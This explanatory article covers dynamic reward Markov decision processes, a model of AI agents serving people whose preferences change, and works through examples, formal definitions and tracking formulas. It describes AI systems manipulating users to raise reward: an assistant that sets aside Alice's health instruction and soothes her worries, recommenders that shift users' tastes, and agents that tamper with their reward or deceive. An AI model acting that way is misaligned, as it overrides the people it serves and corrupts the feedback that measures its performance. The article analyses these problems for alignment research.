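# Dynamic reward Markov decision processes and the problem of changing preferences

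## Why a fixed reward function does not fit people who change

A dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts for a person whose preferences change over time, sometimes because of what the agent does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to study a gap in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Most alignment methods represent what a person wants with one reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent might do, and then train the agent to collect as much reward as it can. The rule stays the same while the agent works, but people's preferences change over years and sometimes within a single conversation, and an assistant that talks with someone every day may be one of the causes.

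### Markov decision processes

The DR-MDP extends an older model of step-by-step choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). The *agent* is whatever makes the choices: a robot, a chatbot, a program that picks videos. At each time step the world is in some *state* s, the agent takes an *action* a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The *reward function* R(s, a, s′) gives a number for that step. A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the *horizon* H is the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward. The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total:

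$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over chance, since the same action can lead to different states.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a small grid as its running example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A diamond that arrives at the second of five steps and stays there adds 4 to the total, while one that arrives at the fourth adds 2, so the agent gets more reward by delivering diamonds early. If the horizon is long enough, the agent can also gain by spending several steps without reward to fetch a diamond from a far corner. With a horizon of one step, it would have no reason to fetch that diamond.

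Everitt and colleagues also list the model's assumptions. One is stationarity, which means that the probabilities of moving from state to state are the same at every step. They find this tolerable because the laws of physics do not change over time. They are less comfortable with the assumption that a designer can always choose rewards so that collecting them amounts to doing the intended task.

A fixed reward function is more of a problem when the reward is supposed to express a person's wishes. The function R does not depend on time, so the same action in the same state, with the same result, earns the same reward at step 1 and at step 1,000. This is correct by definition if the reward is a count of diamonds, but if it is a person's approval, it is an empirical claim that is false over a long enough period. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of measuring one person's preferences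 twice, eighty years apart, and expecting the same function both times.

### Learning the reward from people

Nobody can write the reward function for a helpful conversation by hand. *Reward learning* means inferring it from people's choices, ratings or comparisons. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which contributed much to the success of ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error for reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow requests. Next, they collect people's judgements of its answers and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts how people would judge new answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

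The typical judgement is a choice between two answers, and the usual way of turning choices into scores goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen when the scores are equal, and about a 73 per cent chance when its score is one point higher. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely.

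That fit ignores time. It treats a choice made in March and one made in October as two measurements of the same quantity, and developers then apply the result to people whose preferences may have changed since. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), which Lambert wrote with Thomas Gilbert and Tom Zick, traces this habit to control engineering, where the quantity being minimised, such as energy use, is stable. According to the paper, practitioners assume that shifts in preference across time and context don't make the reward function a worse target. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick also doubt the data, because a labeller's preferences can shift during a long run of comparisons, yet training treats each comparison as independent.

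Removing the reward model does not solve this problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on recorded comparisons, so it still builds in the preferences people had when they made them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises the same objection to research on moral judgements, which often collects a person's judgements in a single session and treats them as settled.

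The simplification does not always cause problems. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and another part, as Lambert describes, rewards models for answers that a program can check. Whether a sum is correct, for example, does not depend on the user's preferences. Assuming fixed preferences is probably also adequate for a ten-minute task. It is harder to justify for an assistant that someone uses for years, but research on such assistants still relies on it. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), a study of personal agents that learn which skills suit which user, holds preferences constant in its main experiments. It includes change only in a stress test, in which every user receives new, randomly drawn preferences halfway through the run.

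### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She therefore asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard these instructions and help her order fast food.

An assistant with a fixed reward function will refuse to order the food if its developers fitted the function to Alice's wishes on the day of her original request, but will order it if they fitted the function to her recent requests. Its decision depends on when the data was collected, which is a poor reason for either choice, and nobody may have noticed that there was a choice to make.

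Alice's message is good evidence of what she wants now, but it leaves room for doubt. She may have recovered and given up the diet for good, or she may be hungry late at night and regret the meal by morning. The difficulty here is a lack of knowledge, which more observation and better statistics will reduce.

Even if the assistant knew exactly what Alice wanted on both dates, it would still have to choose between her earlier instruction and her later order. The instruction is awkward to set aside because Alice gave it with this later moment in mind. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout their analysis that the agent knows every reward function a person could come to have and how each one changes into another. They still find no neat solution, and conclude that the problem comes from the change in preferences itself rather than from uncertainty about them.

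The second half of the story raises the question of whether the assistant may change what Alice wants. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health brought more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. So it ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though she might have found it horrifying when she made the request.

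Combining one person's wishes at different times looks much like combining the wishes of different people, and some of the same theory applies. One difference is that the assistant's actions partly determine what Alice later wants, whereas the rule for counting votes in an election does not determine who the voters are. Because the assistant has influenced the preferences by which Alice judges it, her contentment at the end is weak evidence that it served her well.

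### Independent drift and induced change

Alice could have come to want fast food without the assistant's influence, perhaps because her test results improved or she moved in with friends who live on takeaways. Preference change that would happen whatever the agent did is *independent drift*. Preference change caused by the agent's own actions is *induced change*, as when Alice wants fast food because the assistant kept playing down her worries. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made this distinction in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, for the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show people. They called the two kinds "natural" and "induced" shifts; the 2024 paper uses "natural reward evolution" and "influence".

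Telling the two apart requires comparing how the person changed with how they would have changed had the agent done nothing, which nobody observed. A log of Alice's requests is not enough, because her message may be the same, word for word, in both cases. Even "doing nothing" has to be approximated. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues used a recommender that picks items at random as a rough substitute for having no recommender. Under it, the tastes of their simulated users stayed fairly spread out and drifted in one direction. A recommender optimised by reinforcement learning for long-run engagement drove tastes to a single spot on the opposite side, and one optimised for short-term engagement did the same more weakly. The simulated users' psychology came from an existing model of preference change, and the researchers note that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence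 occurs in practice.

The two kinds of change give an agent different problems. Under independent drift, the agent has to keep up with the user's preferences. *PEARL* (2026), a method for learning about users whose preferences may change, describes the usual pattern, in which someone discovers a new subject or their circumstances change, their tastes shift quickly for a while, and then they settle. This settling is plausible over months, but less so over a lifetime. An agent that keeps learning will fall behind during the quick phase and catch up afterwards. It cannot profit from causing the shift, because independent drift is by definition not caused by the agent.

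Once the agent can change people's preferences, it can use that ability to raise its reward. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more material exists for them or because people who hold them strongly click more. A recommender that is rewarded for engagement and plans far enough ahead can do better by shifting its users toward those tastes. Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well by the usual measures, as long as the user stayed engaged.

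Both induced change and drift can be good or bad. Inducing change may be the whole purpose of a system, such as a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Drift is independent only of the agent in question. A snack company's advertising would have reached Alice whatever the assistant did, so its effects count as drift relative to the assistant, even if she would not welcome them. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and they call for a new discipline, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change preferences.

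### Origins

The economist John Harsanyi wrote about welfare under variable tastes in 1953. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) showed that people who do not discount the future at a constant rate will generally abandon today's best plan later, even when nothing unexpected happens. In Strotz's account, the plan changes because time brings some pleasures nearer, not because the person's tastes change. But Strotz also described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and asked at which date the consumer should be sovereign, which is close to Alice's case without the assistant. Many economists preferred to treat tastes as fixed. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that assuming differences in taste had never explained any significant behaviour. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether someone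 who has worked for fifty years to save Venice, and then stops caring about the city, still has a reason to contribute.

Computer scientists came to the problem by studying agents that interfere with the source of their own reward. Everitt and colleagues studied "reward tampering", which includes agents influencing the feedback from which their reward function is learned. They also mentioned the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more likes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, gave a name to the changes that a system's own behaviour causes in its data, including its population of users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh showed in a simulation that a standard learning algorithm can find a policy that shifts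 users' preferences. Most of this work was about how to remove the incentive for such behaviour. The 2024 paper addressed both this incentive and the older question of which self should count. In its model, each cognitive state of the person (everything inside them that affects how they evaluate an action) has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can move the person from one state to another.

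## How a dynamic reward MDP represents changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues write a DR-MDP as a list of five parts:

$$M=\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta\rangle$$

S and A are the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, with S covering only the world outside the person. Θ (capital theta) is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, and θ is any one of them. An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with a single θ.

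T holds the transition probabilities, which now cover the person as well as the world:

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The transition function T gives the probability that the world will next be in state s_{t+1} and the person in cognitive state θ_{t+1}, given their current states and the agent's action. T models the two jointly because each can affect the other. If Alice's assistant orders her a burger, there is a burger on the table, and she may also want another one tomorrow. How much she wants it may depend on how worried about her health she was when she ate the first. T can represent both independent drift, where the agent's actions don't affect how the cognitive state develops, and induced change, where they do.

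The last part, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), is the numerical rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to one step. Every θ has a rating for every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, Alice in March, worried about her health, has a rating for the burger she will order in October, and Alice in October has one for the salads she ate in March. Most of the model's difficulties come from these ratings across cognitive states.

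### What goes into a cognitive state

In practice, R_θ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if someone used it on the person while they were in θ. (Estimating θ from behaviour is a separate problem.) Such methods don't separate people's preferences from their beliefs, hunger or mistakes, so they can infer that people "prefer" clickbait because they click on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore speak of cognitive states rather than preferences, and they leave open which changes in θ should count as changes in what the person wants. For instance, they find it debatable whether someone who has just had breakfast and doesn't want a second one has acquired a new reward function. A modeller who thinks the reward function hasn't changed can record the breakfast in the state of the world instead.

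Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a variant in which the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs about the world are three separate quantities that change together. A further term represents how designers have the system present information and ask for input. A modeller can then distinguish an assistant that made Alice care less about her health from one that misled her about what is in a burger. However, the system has to infer both beliefs and preferences from the same behaviour, since it can observe neither. The modeller also has to choose which evaluations should count. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a modeller who tracks beliefs could rate every step as the person would under correct beliefs, so that an agent can't gain by deceiving them.

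### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The smallest example that shows the problem has one person, two cognitive states and two actions. Bob starts in his natural state, with a low opinion of conspiracy theories. At each step the agent can do nothing or influence him by exposing him to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer. The world outside Bob never changes, so S has one member and can be ignored.

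| Agent's action | Natural Bob's rating | Influenced Bob's rating | Bob's next cognitive state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 | Natural |
| Influence | −100 | 100 | Influenced |

The last column applies regardless of Bob's state when the agent acts. Influence makes him a believer or keeps him one, and he returns to his natural state as soon as the agent stops influencing him.

Suppose the agent influences Bob twice and then does nothing. Bob is natural at the first step and influenced at the second and third. Natural Bob's total is −100 − 100 + 10 = −190, while influenced Bob's total is 100 + 100 − 100 = 100. Each total covers all three steps, regardless of which preferences Bob had at each step. Natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and influenced Bob wants to keep seeing them even if he stops believing them.

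Let V_θ(π) be the expected total when the agent follows policy π and a person in θ rates every step. The policy π is *optimal with respect to θ* if no other policy does better by that measure:

$$V_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ V_\theta(\pi')\quad\text{for every policy }\pi'$$

Natural Bob's best policy is to do nothing at every step, which is worth 30 to him over three steps. Influenced Bob values that policy at −300. Influenced Bob's best policy is to influence at every step, which is worth 300 to him and −300 to natural Bob. Each has only one optimal policy, and the two differ, so no policy is optimal for both.

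Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is optimal under every θ the person could come to have. The ambiguity is normative because it concerns what ought to happen, not the facts of Bob's case.

Reward functions can differ without making the model ambiguous. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in one cognitive state, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in the other. Both selves prefer inaction, so permanent inaction is optimal for both. The definition of ambiguity also doesn't depend on how much is at stake, so a model in which two selves disagree only about the colour of a lamp is just as ambiguous as Bob's.

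The ratings in Bob's table are invented, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity relies on them. They chose values that seemed plausible for Bob to give if asked in each state to rate the agent's actions. The exact sizes don't matter, because the ambiguity would remain with ratings of 1 and 0 as long as natural Bob preferred inaction and influenced Bob preferred influence.

The sizes of the ratings matter once someone adds one self's ratings to another's. Over a long enough run, influenced Bob's repeated 100s outweigh the single −100 that natural Bob gives to the step that converts him. A critic might answer that if conversion is so bad, natural Bob should have given it a much larger penalty, one that grows with the length of the run. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compare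 this escalation to strategic voting. It is one reason to doubt that the ratings of different selves share a common scale. Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense.

### Turning the model into an ordinary MDP

Before an agent can act for Bob, someone has to decide how to combine the ratings. A DR-MDP expresses this decision as a utility function U(ξ), where ξ is a *trajectory*, the record of every world state, cognitive state and action in a run. U assigns each trajectory a number, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected U. U might add up only natural Bob's ratings, rate each step as Bob would at that moment, or do something more elaborate.

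Once U is in place, the DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary MDP. Carroll and colleagues prove that for every U there is an ordinary MDP in which exactly the same policies are optimal. Their construction keeps the agent's actions and changes everything else:

- The new state is the whole history so far, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, s_t, θ_t).
- Each transition adds the latest action, the new state of the world and the new cognitive state to the end of that history, with the same probabilities as before.
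- The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it equals U(ξ) for the finished record.

The total reward for a run is then U(ξ), so ranking policies by expected reward is the same as ranking them by expected U.

With two steps, Bob's example has four possible records. If U adds up natural Bob's ratings, the final reward is 20 for doing nothing twice, −90 for influencing him once (at either step) and −200 for influencing him twice. If U adds up influenced Bob's ratings, these rewards become −200, 0 and 200. The two MDPs have the same states and transitions, but the optimal policy is to do nothing twice in the first and to influence Bob twice in the second.

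*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes storing history in the state as the traditional way to handle a reward that depends on more than the present state. In one of its examples, a care robot should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether giving a pill now is good depends on when the patient took the last one, so the state has to include that information.

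Recording the whole history can create a very large number of states, which slows down many solution methods. Bob's two actions produce more than a million possible records after twenty steps. Often a modeller can store much less. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with two states and a reward only for the first arrival in one of them. Adding one bit that records whether that arrival has happened turns it into an ordinary MDP with four states. Similarly, a U that rates each step as the person would at that moment needs only the current θ. Carroll and colleagues leave open which other choices of U need less than the whole history. But some extra information may still be necessary. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines three ways of specifying a task and proves that, for each, some tasks have no reward function that captures them using only the present state.

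Because of the reduction, a DR-MDP needs no new theory of optimal choice once U is fixed, but the reduction doesn't help with choosing U. It works equally well for a U that ignores natural Bob, a U that ignores influenced Bob and a U that rewards the agent for making both miserable. Engineers make a similar value judgement in multi-objective MDPs, where they must weigh, say, speed against fuel before they can compute a best policy. With a person, the agent's actions also help determine which of the competing selves ever exists. Kanwal and Tran independently conclude that the model leaves alignment underdetermined until someone says which of the changing preferences should count.

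### Putting θ into the state

The reduction may suggest that the DR-MDP is unnecessary, since an ordinary MDP could include θ in its state from the start and use a single reward function that depends on it. Bob's state would be "natural" or "influenced", much as a robot's state might be "indoors" or "outdoors".

When the agent converts Bob, the step begins with natural Bob and ends with influenced Bob, so the modeller still has to decide whose rating to use as the reward. Natural Bob's is the obvious choice, since he is the one there when the agent acts. Choosing every reward this way amounts to choosing the U that rates each step as the person would at that moment, but Carroll and colleagues show that this U can recommend something no self wants.

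In their example, the person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in one state, and inaction 25 and influence 20 in the other. Suppose influence leads to the state with the higher ratings and inaction leads back. Starting from the lower-rating state, an agent that does nothing for three steps collects 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. If it influences the person twice and then stops, it collects 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The agent gains by keeping the person in the state with higher ratings, though both selves would rather it had done nothing at every step. A defender of this U could reply that the person is better off with the higher ratings. This is a possible view of welfare, but it assumes that a 20 from one self represents more welfare than a 5 from the other, and it overrides a judgement the two selves share.

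If the modeller instead leaves the rewards unspecified, the MDP with θ in its state is as incomplete as a DR-MDP without a U.

In Bob's case, the enlarged MDP would contain the same four numbers as the table above, but they would apply to different steps than in the DR-MDP. Natural Bob's −100 applies only while he is natural in the enlarged MDP, whereas it applies at every step in the DR-MDP, because natural Bob also objects to what the agent would show him after his conversion.

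The objection is mathematically correct, since a large enough MDP can reproduce any DR-MDP with a chosen U. But a DR-MDP keeps the ratings of different selves separate until someone decides how to combine them, which makes that decision visible and easier to compare with alternatives. *Subjective functions* (2025) faces the same question about a model in which an agent chooses its own goals and its reward depends on the goal it has chosen. That model also reduces to a "flat" MDP with a larger state, but the paper defends the layered version as easier to compute with and closer to human psychology. Carroll and colleagues do not claim that DR-MDPs are easier to compute with, and they mostly set efficiency aside.

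### One true reward function

Another way to avoid the problem is to deny that preferences change. Perhaps Alice has wanted the same thing all along, and her different requests reflect hunger, worry and poor information. She would then have one true reward function, and the agent's job would be to find it.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, but they mostly argue that nobody could obtain it. One could try to correct people's answers for error, but that requires a model of how the answers differ from what people want. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, is plainly wrong as a description of people. Learning the errors from data is hard because different combinations of wants and errors can produce the same behaviour. A chess player who keeps losing may be a weak player trying to win or a strong one trying to lose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, whom Carroll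 and colleagues cite, showed that no general method can separate wants from errors without further assumptions about the person.

The other approach would be to ask the person under ideal conditions. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who would know and perceive everything. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put Alice in either condition and ask her about fast food.

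These arguments are practical, so they don't rule out a true reward function that no one can access. They do show that an agent working from learned rewards will encounter different reward functions on different occasions, whether because Alice has changed or because the measurement has. A true function would also have to determine how far Alice's wishes in March should override her wishes in October. That requires ranking whole trajectories, so the function would itself be a U, and anyone who believes in it would still have to specify it.

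Kanwal and Tran keep a true reward function in their variant, defined as the person's actual well-being over the whole trajectory. They accept that a system can only estimate this. The system might raise its estimate by changing the person, so they don't let it maximise the estimate freely, and they limit how it may change the person's preferences and beliefs.

### The personal trainer

Most people who hear about Bob side with his natural self. If a mathematical property made natural Bob the better judge, it could serve as the basis for a general rule for choosing U. Carroll and colleagues use a second story to argue that there may be no such property.

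Diana is tired and doomscrolling. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana rates inaction 10 and a nudge −100. Energised Diana rates inaction −100 and a nudge 100, even for times when she will be tired and won't welcome the nudge. The rewards and transitions are the same as in Bob's example, and only the labels differ. Yet the trainer seems far less sinister than the agent that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and one could argue that energised Diana is the better guide to what she cares about.

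Suppose the agent should leave Bob alone and the trainer should nudge Diana. A rule that depends only on the mathematics cannot be right about both, because it would receive the same input in each case and return the same answer. Someone could write a U that names natural Bob and energised Diana as the selves to follow, but the answer would then come from that person rather than from the structure of the model.

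The argument is valid, but it depends on the two verdicts being different, which Carroll and colleagues only assume for the sake of argument. In their own table, they mark leaving Diana alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, and they ask whether it would be paternalistic to bother her against her present wish. By those verdicts, a rule of always doing nothing is acceptable in both stories. The verdicts differ more clearly if Diana is replaced by a patient whose fever has made him delirious. He refuses the medicine that would clear his head, would be grateful for it once lucid, and would relapse without it. Ratings like Diana's fit him too, and few people would leave him untreated.

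One could also object that the model is incomplete. If it matters that Bob was misled while Diana merely got off the couch, the modeller should include that difference, and the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result partly relies on leaving such things out, but reply that it will be very hard in practice to include everything that matters and to get people to express it in their ratings. Reward learning could therefore well produce the same or nearly the same numbers for cases that should be treated in opposite ways. A richer model would help, but somebody would still have to decide that deception counts against a change and exercise doesn't. The result therefore supports a modest claim, that the mathematics has to be combined with a judgement about which changes are acceptable.

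In a toy example, a designer can make that judgement case by case. The designers of a social media recommender face far too many cases to do this, since any post might change someone's hobbies, travel plans or party loyalty. They have to choose one general U and hope it does well in situations they never considered.

### Reachable selves and wishes about change

The model includes only *reachable* cognitive states. A state θ is reachable if, under at least one policy, the person has some chance of being in it at some step. This excludes Firth's ideal observer and any self that a person aspires to but that nothing the agent does could bring about. Carroll and colleagues adopt the restriction to keep the analysis simple. Lifting it could only make ambiguity more common, since a policy would have to be optimal for additional selves. Someone would also have to decide which imaginary selves should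 count.

Oddly, the restriction also means that influenced Bob's ratings count only because the agent has the power to influence him. Without that power, influenced Bob would be unreachable, the model would be unambiguous, and inaction would be the right policy. A more persuasive agent must therefore consider the views of more selves, including selves that only its own persuasion could produce.

The other limit is that R_θ rates only a state of the world, an action and the next state of the world, not the move from one θ to another. Natural Bob's −100 therefore applies to the agent's act of influence, not to his becoming a believer. He can't directly express that he wouldn't mind the material itself but would hate to be convinced by it. A modeller can work around this by including enough information in the state of the world to identify the person's θ. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting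 reward functions rate changes of cognitive state directly, which would make it easier to represent people's wishes about their own preferences.

Kanwal and Tran treat such wishes as constraints on which policies the system may use. One constraint rules out policies if the person, judging by their final preferences, would reject too much of what happened. Influenced Bob would reject very little, so this kind of constraint can protect him only alongside others that limit how the system may change him along the way.

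## Learning and following preferences that drift on their own

Suppose nothing Alice's assistant does affects what she wants. Her preferences still change, and the assistant has to track them. How well it can do so depends on how fast people's preferences change and how much of the variation in their answers is noise.

### How often people change their answers

*Moral Change or Noise?* measured this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each question described the patients by eight features, such as their number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and their years on the waiting list. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in up to five sessions at most three days apart. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants,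 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and the results describe this group.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. Someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their usual answer about 34 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on how many sessions they completed, so 20 per cent is more than half the rate expected by chance.

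The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice for new pairs of patients. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Unstable people were harder to predict. A small neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 percentage points. The researchers then trained a network on a single session and tested it on later ones. In the unstable group, the network's error rose with the number of questions since training for three of the four training sessions, and the result for the other narrowly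 missed statistical significance. This is partly due to how the researchers formed the group, since they chose people whose sessions were inconsistent with one another.

Shopping records track purchases, which can change much faster than tastes. In *MEMOIR*, Bae (2026) compared the mix of product categories in about 99,000 Amazon users' review histories from one month to the next. On a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap), the average difference was 0.795. A person with constant tastes who buys a laptop in May and a coat in June would score 1. Amazon's recommendations may also have caused some of the change, and that part would not be drift independent of Amazon.

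### Change, noise and mood

If Alice answers a question differently in October than in March, she may have misread it, she may be tired, she may have learned something about burgers, or she may want something different. An assistant should ignore a misreading. Tiredness is harder to handle because it affects all her answers that evening, so averaging them does not remove it, though it will be gone by morning. New information can change her opinion of a burger without changing what she cares about.

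The timing of the answers helps separate some of these cases. If people contradict themselves within an hour, the cause is probably noise. Drift, unlike noise alone, gives a reason to expect more disagreement as the time between two sessions grows. The weak correlation in the kidney study is therefore its best evidence that noise was not the only cause of disagreement, though it covers two weeks at most.

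*Moral Change or Noise?* also argues that people's instability was not just random, because they were less stable on pairs they found difficult and when they weighed more features. But fixed preferences with random error would also make people less stable on difficult pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose fixed scores for two patients differ by 3 points picks the lower-scoring one about 5 per cent of the time. If the scores differ by half a point, this rises to 38 per cent.

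Even a real trend can be ambiguous. The participants with stable answers came to rely more and more on the one feature they cared about most. They may have been working out what they thought, in which case an assistant should follow their later answers. Or they may have been getting tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case it should follow their earlier ones. A learning method that gives recent answers more weight is appropriate only if the first explanation is right. The researchers conclude that it is impossible to tell from choices alone why someone changed, and that people should also be asked for their reasons.

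### Questions that shift the answers

The way a system asks about preferences can change what people report. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They taught every participant these rewards, then showed them pairs of short routes and asked which was better. One route might earn more points while the other reflects better decisions and leaves the vehicle closer to its destination, so a person who knows the rewards perfectly could reasonably choose either.

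In one experiment with 124 people, some participants saw each route's points total on the screen, others saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a control group saw neither. Participants' choices moved towards the standard they were shown, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to judge by one of the two standards also worked, with ten people in each group. Only the training on points totals carried over to a different game, perhaps because the other standard was too tiring to apply. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings.

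The rewards in this game were the same for everyone, so the differences came from the way people turned rewards into choices. The researchers see this as a tool, since developers could train people to answer in the way their algorithm assumes. It also makes drift harder to measure. If a company redesigns its feedback form between March and October, the reward functions it fits may differ even though its users' preferences have not changed. The experiments did not test whether people's views about their own lives are harder or easier to shift in this way than their views about a game they have just learned.

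### Learning the cognitive states and how they change

A DR-MDP needs a reward function for every cognitive state θ, and the transition probabilities between these states. One person's history rarely provides enough data for either. Carroll and colleagues therefore outline a procedure, their Algorithm 1, that pools data from many people. It takes a group of people whose current θ is known and a set of recorded trajectories, and proceeds as follows:

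1. For each θ, gather everyone who is currently in it and apply a reward-learning method to their judgements. The result is one estimated reward function for that θ.
2. From the recorded trajectories, estimate how likely each combination of world state, cognitive state and action is to lead to each next state.

The procedure estimates how Alice will rate burgers once she stops worrying about her health from the ratings of people who have already stopped worrying. It estimates how soon she might stop from people who used to worry as she does. If 30 of 200 such people had stopped a month later while their assistants did nothing, her estimated chance of stopping is 15 per cent a month.

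The procedure relies on strong assumptions, including that θ is observed, although it cannot be observed directly. The closest existing work that Carroll and colleagues know of is their own 2022 study of recommenders, in which they had to infer θ from each simulated user's history. They could do so only because they assumed a known link between θ and the user's choices.

People in the same θ must also share a reward function and respond to events in the same way. This is more plausible when θ includes more about a person, such as their temperament, beliefs and past diets. But the data have to cover every θ and every kind of transition, which is harder with a richer θ. Ten yes-or-no features already give 1,024 cognitive states. Data from today's population also can't include examples of a state that nobody has been in, such as one that only a much more persuasive assistant could produce.

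*Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) reviews two decades of results on acting under drift by minimising a changing loss, and finds that recovering a person's changing hidden objective from their behaviour has received comparatively little attention.

### How far an estimate falls behind

Even with a good model, an assistant has to keep revising its estimate of where the person is now. A simple case shows what this costs. Let x_t be how much Alice likes fast food at step t, and suppose it rises by v at every step. At each step she gives a rating y_t, which equals x_t plus random noise with variance σ². The assistant moves its estimate x̂_t a fraction λ of the way towards the latest rating:

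$$\hat{x}_{t+1}=\hat{x}_t+\lambda\,(y_t-\hat{x}_t)$$

Write e_t for the gap x_t − x̂_t and n_t for the noise in the rating. Subtracting the estimate from the true value gives

$$e_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,e_t+v-\lambda n_t$$

The noise averages out to zero, so the average gap e settles where e = (1 − λ)e + v, which gives e = v/λ. The estimate therefore stays 1/λ steps behind Alice for as long as she keeps moving.

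Noise makes the gap vary around this average. Its variance s² settles where s² = (1 − λ)²s² + λ²σ², which gives s² = λσ²/(2 − λ), or about λσ²/2 when λ is small. Adding the squared lag gives the expected squared error:

$$\frac{v^2}{\lambda^2}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}$$

A larger λ reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best compromise:

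$$\lambda^*=\left(\frac{4v^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With v = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the best λ is about 0.12. The table compares this rate with a slower and a faster one, using the exact formula for the noise.

| λ | Lag | Typical error from noise | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.117 (best) | 0.085 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The slow assistant is hardly affected by noise but acts on what Alice wanted fifty steps ago, while the fast one is only two steps behind but overreacts to every odd answer.

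At the best λ, the typical error is proportional to v^(1/3)σ^(2/3), so drift eight times as fast doubles the error, while noise eight times as large quadruples it. Reducing noise by asking clearer questions may therefore help an assistant more than a better tracking method would. Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, derive the same exponents for an agent that estimates a person's preferences from the last L observations. A longer history averages out more noise but contains more outdated evidence, and the best L grows as (σ/v)^(2/3).

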